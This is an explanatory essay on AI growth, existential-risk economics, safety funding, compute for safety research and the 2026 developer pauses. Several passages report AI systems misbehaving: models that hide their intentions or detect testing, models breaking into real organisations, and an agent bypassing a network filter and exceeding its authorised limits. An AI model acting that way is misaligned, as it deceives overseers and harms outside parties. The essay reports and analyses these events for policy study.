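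The example is a limited guide to an AI boom. In the model, people learn whether the technology is dangerous simply as time passes, even if hardly anybody uses it. If people instead learn mainly by using it, slower adoption also means slower learning. The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example, so it can't describe growth of 10%.

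### Why the three papers disagree

| Paper | What happens if society waits | What faster growth implies |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | it stays safe | some risk of extinction is worth taking, depending on θ |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | existing dangers remain | total risk often falls, if safety keeps up |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | it learns how dangerous the technology is | adoption should be slower if the damage would be large |

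Much of the disagreement is about whether waiting is safe, which depends on the main danger. Slowing all research would also delay defences against criminals using AI that anyone can already download. But holding off on training new systems would avoid the dangers they pose and give researchers time to learn. An AI boom would probably bring both kinds of danger, but the largest risks that experts worry about come from future systems, so the case for speed is weaker for AI than for technology in general.

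The papers also consider different harms. Acemoglu and Lensman consider cyberattacks, mass unemployment and disinformation. Some of the economy can recover from these and change course, but no one would survive extinction to learn from it.

They are closer on policy than the table suggests. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. A government could accept all of their reasoning and still regulate risky technologies, for example by keeping an untested AI system out of power stations.

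### More money, but for whom?

Actual spending is tiny compared with Jones's figure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 on efforts aimed specifically at reducing existential risks of all kinds. They think this leaves out a lot, such as ordinary public health spending that also helps against the worst pandemics. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, some 600 of them on technical research. Developers do not publish comparable figures for their safety budgets, so nobody can say whether the AI boom has raised or lowered safety's share of spending.

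A field that small could not absorb $300 billion a year. At $1 million per researcher, including computing costs, the money would pay for 300,000 people. Training even a tenth of them would take years. Early in a boom, extra money might mostly raise the pay of people already in the field.

Some funding for AI safety would rise automatically in a boom, because it depends on the value of AI companies. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received a stake worth about $130 billion and promised $25 billion for medical research and for making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A crash in AI shares would shrink these fortunes, and safety charities might then lose funding just as developers were cutting costs. The charities might also hesitate to criticise the companies whose success pays for their work.

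Salaries are a harder problem for governments. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to assess severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000. Companies also compete for researchers who make models more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Faster growth would widen these gaps, and some safety researchers would change jobs.

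Those who stay may find it more expensive to object. If an employee owns $5 million of her company's shares and a delayed release cuts the price by 10%, she loses $500,000. This can affect what she recommends even if the company puts no pressure on her.

### Computing power and time to test

Safety researchers need to run experiments on the most capable models, so they compete for chips with colleagues building the next model and with paying customers. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, had resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

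Most developers don't say how they divide their computing power, so researchers who model the question have to assume a split. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts with 50% for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Suppose a developer with that split moved half of its capabilities share to safety, raising safety from 5% to 30%. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how much this would delay a milestone that was two years away. If the developer's total computing power never grew, and progress was proportional to the computing power used, the milestone would take four years. If its computing power doubled every six months, the milestone would take just under 30 months, because the next doubling would replace the computing power moved to safety.

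An investment boom therefore reduces the time this kind of safety work takes. However, six months is a long lead to give a competitor, and a developer that instead diverted the chips from serving customers would lose sales immediately.

Delaying a model's release becomes more expensive as the market grows. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's sales by 20%. A month's delay would cost about $0.8 billion in sales if the developer sells $50 billion a year, and $3.3 billion if it sells $200 billion. Both losses are 1.7% of annual sales, so the larger one is no harder to afford. But managers have to defend the larger figure to investors, and the evaluators asking for another month may be no more certain than before that it is needed.

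Testing had already become more hurried before any jump in growth. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, after allowing six months for GPT-4. Part of this reduction may be harmless, because automated tests can be faster without being worse. But some dangers appear only when a model works on a long task, and evaluators are running out of tasks that are long enough. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, said in May 2026 that its estimates were unreliable for tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours.

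### Can AI do the safety work?

A shortage of people would matter much less if AI systems could do safety research, and they already do part of it. In 2025, Anthropic built an AI agent to investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. The agent found the flaw in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Such an agent would help a human investigator but would be a poor replacement for one, since a flaw that nobody planted could be harder to recognise.

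Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers all research, not only safety. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging outside evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

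Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving a score on a research benchmark, from the broader ones that most work requires. This matters for safety because much of capabilities research has a score to improve, while safety researchers often have to decide what to measure. For example, a model that gives no dangerous answers in testing may be safe, or it may have detected that it was being tested.

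Suppose AI could instantly do 90% of the work of capabilities research and 70% of the work of safety research. People doing the remaining work could then produce up to ten times as much capabilities research but only 3.3 times as much safety research, so safety would fall behind even though its researchers had become far more productive. Under other conditions, safety research could speed up more than capabilities research. Cunningham and colleagues note that a shortage of computing power for experiments may hold back AI's improvement of its own algorithms, and some safety research needs only small models.

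Developers would still have to trust the results. If a model has learned to hide its intentions and a copy of it checks the next model, the next model may end up with the same problem. People can check a proof or rerun an experiment, but they can't carefully read a thousand research reports a day. Developers could have weaker models that they trust more do some of the checking, but those models would miss things that only the stronger model would notice.

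### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic weakened its most important promise before the year's serious incidents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop developing more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what other companies did, though a company might reasonably think that stopping alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead.

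The pauses began after the Hugging Face break-in in July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the final training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The evaluations were safety work, so halting them meant Anthropic learned less about what its models could do.

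OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. An agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

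Amodei disagreed. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see dangerous results during training, instead of receiving the finished model shortly before release. They would make more difference if they could publish their findings and the company had to respond. Coordination is harder, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Anthropic and OpenAI also joined the White House's voluntary accord later that month.

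Developers made these decisions because agents had broken into computer systems or a model had failed tests, and those failures had become public or soon might. They were not responding to GDP. Still, the pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks during an investment boom, while sales are growing fast, which counts against the view that competition makes any pause impossible.

The completed pauses are weak evidence of what would happen in a growth jump, because they were short and the developers themselves decided when it was safe to resume. Their financial cost is also unclear, since no company has published an estimate of the revenue it lost. In a jump, a developer might have to decide whether to pause with several times the sales at stake, while governments counted on the tax revenue and pension funds held its shares. A serious incident would probably still stop it for a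 while, but an ambiguous test result would be easier to explain away.
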